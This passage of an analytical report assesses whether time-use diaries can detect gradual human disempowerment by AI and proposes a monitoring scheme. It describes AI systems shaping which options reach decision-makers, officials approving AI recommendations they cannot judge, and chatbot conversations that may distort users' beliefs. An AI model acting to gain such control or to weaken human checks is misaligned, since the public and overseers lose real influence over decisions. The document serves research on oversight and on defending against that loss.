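| Politics | The complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policy and security, whether democratic processes still affect outcomes | Very little |

None of these metrics is a measure of time use. Most concern who produces something or who decides, and a diary records neither.

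At least one of the cultural metrics already has a rough counterpart. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that about half of new online articles were written mainly by AI, a share that had barely changed in more than a year. But Graphite counted published articles, while Kulveit and colleagues want to know about content that many people consume. If human-written articles attract most readers, AI's share of what people read could be far below half.

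### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies behave. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, however, people have organized against technologies, regulated them and put them to unexpected uses. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when a rumor causes a run on a sound bank, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives.

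The objection is serious, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect competition to push aside those who resist AI, and companies to use their growing wealth to weaken political opposition. Their argument explains why resistance might fail but does not show that it will. Jedlička identifies ways society could change course, without showing that any would be strong enough.

If people can reverse a decline in their influence, as the critique suggests, extending the past trend in a straight line gives a poor forecast. A published warning may help cause the reversal, in which case it would later look like a false alarm.

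### The case for diaries

The argument for using diaries starts from the third step, that influence depends on participation. If that is right, a survey of what people do all day, paid and unpaid, measures something close to the cause of influence. If people work less, it can also show whether they spend the freed time on community groups or on television.

Brookings' *Counting AI* recommends expanding time use surveys to distinguish time spent on tasks with AI from time spent without it, with the aim of improving statistics on productivity and household production. For early warning, it proposes a separate index that would convert AI companies' usage records into a common unit and break them down by industry and region. A surge in AI use in legal services, for example, might come before a change in the demand for lawyers. The index could track AI use almost in real time, but heavy use wouldn't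 necessarily mean displacement, since lawyers might use AI a great deal while taking on more clients.

### Four requirements for an early indicator

A useful warning sign has to change early, respond when people have lost influence, stay steady when they haven't, and reach the public in time to act. Time use diaries have trouble meeting each of these four requirements.

Time use figures may change late because people can lose bargaining power before they lose any work. If Ruth's employer could replace her with software next month, she would be in a weak position to ask for a raise today, even though her diary would still show a full working day. Early job losses would also be too small to see in the surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks the jobs of 4.6 million workers through payroll records. Since ChatGPT's release, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds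 has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

That gap is worrying for young workers but would barely register in a national average. Workers of that age held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3 percent of jobs at all ages. If the same share applies to young workers, those in the most exposed occupations hold about 2.8 percent of all jobs. A gap of 5.8 percentage points a year would then cut total employment by 0.16 percent a year, which is equivalent to about 18 seconds of the average American's 3.0 hours of daily work. Over the three and a half years to spring 2026, this adds up to about one minute a day, but the smallest change ATUS can detect is about 15 minutes.

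Time use also changes for many reasons besides AI. Socializing fell before most people had used a chatbot, and recessions cut working hours without taking away anyone's vote. In many industrial countries, the working week shortened greatly between the late nineteenth century and the mid-twentieth, while workers gained votes and unions. An analyst who treated those shorter hours as a sign of disempowerment would have been wrong, because they coincided with one of the largest gains in ordinary people's influence.

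Publication is slow too, since analysts have to pool several years of diaries to detect a modest change. The tolerable delay depends on when the damage becomes hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A warning that arrives after people's influence has declined could still be useful if they can regain it.

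The remaining requirement, that the indicator respond to influence itself, is the most important. A few invented cases show how diaries perform.

### What diaries would show in different cases

**Shorter hours with secure income and political power.** A country taxes AI companies and pays everyone a dividend, which voters can raise or lower at each election. People cut their paid work by an hour a day and spend the time with their families. ATUS would easily detect the fall in paid work, and an analyst looking for disempowerment would raise a false alarm.

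Suppose that in a second country a minister can cut the dividend at any time, elections have become a formality, and the government no longer needs anyone's taxes. Citizens there have lost much of their leverage, as in a rentier state, but until the dividend is cut, their time-use diaries could be identical to those in the first country.

Time use surveys can miss a loss of human oversight when working hours stay the same. For example, a benefits officer who used to decide 20 claims a day, spending 24 minutes on each, might now approve an AI system's recommendations on 240 claims a day, spending two minutes on each. The officer's diary would show 480 minutes of work under the same activity code in both cases. If the officer can no longer tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, the public has lost a human check on the system.

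Parts of this case are already realistic. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI spreading piece by piece through government, including the administration of public services. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Neither report shows that people have lost control, since a person supervising a machine can still be in charge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines the extreme version, in which elections continue but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend.

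**More time in civic life but less influence.** People with more free time might go to council meetings and write to their representatives. Officials might have an AI system summarize the letters and draft policies, then adopt its drafts regardless of what people wrote. The diaries would record more civic time, which could be mistaken for a sign of a healthier democracy.

Civic time can also fall while a person's influence grows. A tenant who would once have given up on a housing appeal after three hours of paperwork might finish it with AI in one hour and win. The large share of AI conversations about government services in the Google data from Iscenko and colleagues could reflect many such cases.

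| Case | What the diaries show | What an analyst might conclude | What happened to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend that voters control | Much less paid work | Disempowerment | Unchanged |
| Dividend that a minister controls | Much less paid work | Disempowerment | Fell |
| Officials approve what they can't judge | No change | No cause for concern | Fell |
| Citizens whom officials ignore | More civic time | Greater influence | Fell |
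| Successful appeal with AI | Less civic time | Disengagement | Rose |

The diary evidence is the same in both cases, so an analyst who relied on it alone would be right only in the second, by luck.

Small samples also make civic life hard to measure. Only a tenth of ATUS respondents describe a Tuesday, so at the 2025 sample size about 12 diaries would cover an American election day. Official voter counts are far better evidence of turnout. If 1 percent of people took part in rarer civic activities on an average day, that share would have to fall to about 0.4 percent before ATUS could reliably detect the change between two years.

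### Separating use from loss of control

Asking people about AI use will not solve the problem. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before. The planned ATUS questions could record the same minutes of AI use in both cases.

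The post suggests several ways to tell them apart. Researchers could interview people about how they use AI, ask whether they feel disempowered, or test whether they can predict what a system will do. They could also send human supervisors decisions that contain deliberate errors and count how many errors get through. For the benefits officer, this test would reveal much more than a diary. It would still miss some failures. A commenter points out that supervisors may spot a problem but do nothing for fear of legal liability, or act too slowly to prevent harm.

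Much depends on what people do with the advice they get from chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

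Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common type of severe case, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the data come from its product.

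Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so a survey that asks whether people were happy with the AI's help could make harmful conversations look helpful. The harm also depends on what was said. Two people who each spent 20 minutes discussing a partner with Claude would have the same diary entry, even if one was thinking through a disagreement and the other was getting a script for a breakup.

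The study covers individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns whole institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a link. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone. If the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, a growing amount of important work could drift away from what humans want, even with a human involved in every task.

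### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking this erosion. They propose tracking "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Analysts would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

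A five-member committee that decides by majority vote gives a simple example. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten.

| Seats that AI holds | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed | With only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

On a five-member committee that decides by majority, three humans can still outvote two AI members, but only if all three agree. If a third AI replaces one of the humans, the AI members hold a majority and the humans can no longer decide anything without them. The remaining humans might spend just as long in meetings as before, so their time-use diaries would not show when this happened.

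AI can gain power without holding a seat on a decision-making body. Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which an AI system shapes which options reach the human decision-makers. If software cuts 50 job applicants to three and a committee of five people chooses among them, a count of seats would suggest that humans made the whole decision. The count would also mislead if the committee always accepted the applicant the software ranked first. Analysts therefore need to see how an organization makes decisions in practice as well as its formal rules.

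Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether an organization could return decisions to people. One risk of the minimum levels is that an agency required to show a human signature on every decision can hire someone to sign them without reviewing them.

### Existing indexes and dashboards

At least two public trackers already claim to follow AI's growing influence, and neither focuses on time use. One of them, the website *Tracking AI Influence*, is explicitly about gradual disempowerment. It collects indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, and related news.

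*The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (Bureau of AI, 2026), published by an AI governance company, combines 12 measures into a monthly score. The scale starts at 0, set to the day of ChatGPT's release, and 100 means that AI is effectively in charge. The score for October 2026 was 40.5.

| Part of the index | Weight | October score | Leading example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | 32% | 65.3 | Code changes that AI agents opened |
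| What AI can do | 22% | 51.0 | Test results of new models |
| How much people lean on it | 20% | 24.8 | Businesses that use AI |
| What AI broke | 14% | 16.5 | False material from AI in court cases |
| Money and compute | 12% | 54.3 | Technology companies' investment |

The company subtracts 5.4 points for AI rules in force from a weighted total of 45.9. Reliance on AI contributes only about 5 of the 45.9 points, and it fell slightly in October. That month's rise came entirely from spending and from what AI agents did. A data center can raise the score even if no one loses influence.

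The index also projects that human control will end in December 2031. It had risen by 11.5 points in a year and was 59.5 points short of 100, a gap it would close in a little over five years at the same pace. The date therefore depends on the company's own choice of what counts as 100 and on linear extrapolation, the kind of forecast that Jedlička's critique makes doubtful.

Two academic projects address related questions. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. It would help to show whether a few companies were gaining control, which is a different danger from humans as a whole losing it. Stanford's Transformation Tracker looks for signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven of its 12 indicators showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two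 showed strong evidence. One of those two is the rising share of income going to capital instead of labor, but that share was rising long before generative AI.

### A proposed monitoring scheme

The scheme proposed below uses time-use diaries to decide when to investigate and other evidence to decide whether to raise an alarm. Its thresholds are starting points for debate.

The diary series are the four main outcomes specified earlier. Analysts would pool 2023–2025 as a permanent baseline and compare each later three-year period with it. Measured this way, small declines accumulate into a visible one, which might never show in comparisons with only the previous few years. But the baseline already includes any effect AI had by 2025.

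| Series | Whose diaries | Fall that prompts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | People aged 25 to 64 | 11 minutes a day |
| Primary childcare | Adults living with a child under 13 | 8 minutes a day |
| Homework and research for a class | Students aged 15 and over, in term time | 14 minutes a day |
| Socializing and communicating | Everyone aged 15 and over | 3 minutes a day |

These are observed falls that chance alone would rarely produce, judged by the stricter threshold used when testing four outcomes. They are calculated on the assumption that ATUS stays at its 2025 size and that each year includes about 3,800 diaries for the first group, 1,500 for the second and 390 for the third. The assumed standard deviations are 270, 130, 110 and 80 minutes. A true fall must be about a third larger than the fall listed to reach the threshold 80 percent of the time.

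Investigators would first look for ordinary explanations, such as a recession, a switch to web diaries or an older population. They would then work out how much of the fall came from fewer people doing the activity and how much from participants spending less time on it, and see which other activities gained time. A sharp change in monthly employment or payroll data should start the same investigation without waiting for the diaries. Investigators could not make the first full comparison, of 2026–2028 with the baseline, until about mid-2029.

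Three companion measures would then help to decide whether people had lost influence.

- **Labor share.** This is the part of national income that goes to workers. Since it may already be falling for other reasons, the warning sign would be three years in a row of decline faster than its average pace between 2000 and 2019.
- **Who takes decisions.** A fixed sample of public agencies and large companies would report who can make or block important decisions, including who draws up the options. An independent body would also slip faulty AI recommendations into their ordinary work and catch any errors before they reached the public. With 1,000 such cases a year, it could detect a fall of about 5 percentage points from a starting point of 80 percent caught. If the same few officials handled most of the cases, it would need more.
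- **Ability to perform without AI.** Each year, a random sample of staff would do part of their job without AI. With 400 people in each round, a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations would be detectable.

The tests of unaided ability should cover only the skills people need to check AI's work or resume doing it themselves. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has GPS. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for research into which kinds of thinking people can safely delegate and which abilities they need to keep. Ruth's test might be whether she can still find an error in a set of accounts. Slow mental arithmetic would matter much less.

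The figures would justify an alarm only if people were clearly losing control over decisions and there was also a warning sign in either the labor share or people's unaided ability. Falls in the labor share and in the paid work recorded in diaries should not be enough, even together, because both can happen when people simply choose to work less. In the country with a voter-controlled dividend, for example, both would fall while people kept their power.

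A hypothetical calculation shows why the second stage matters. Suppose that serious disempowerment is under way in 10 percent of three-year periods. The diaries cross a threshold in 60 percent of those periods, and in 20 percent of the others because of recessions and similar causes. Over 100 periods, the diaries would produce 6 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so only a quarter of their warnings would be right. Now suppose that the decision measure deteriorates in 70 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the others, independently of the diaries. Counting only the warnings that pass both stages would leave an average of 4.2 correct warnings and 1.8 false ones, so 70 percent would be right.

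But requiring both would miss nearly six in ten of the real cases, including the benefits office, where the diaries never change. The decision and ability tests should therefore run every year and be able to trigger an alarm, whatever the diaries show. They could begin in a few agencies well before 2029, first in offices where officials already approve AI recommendations.
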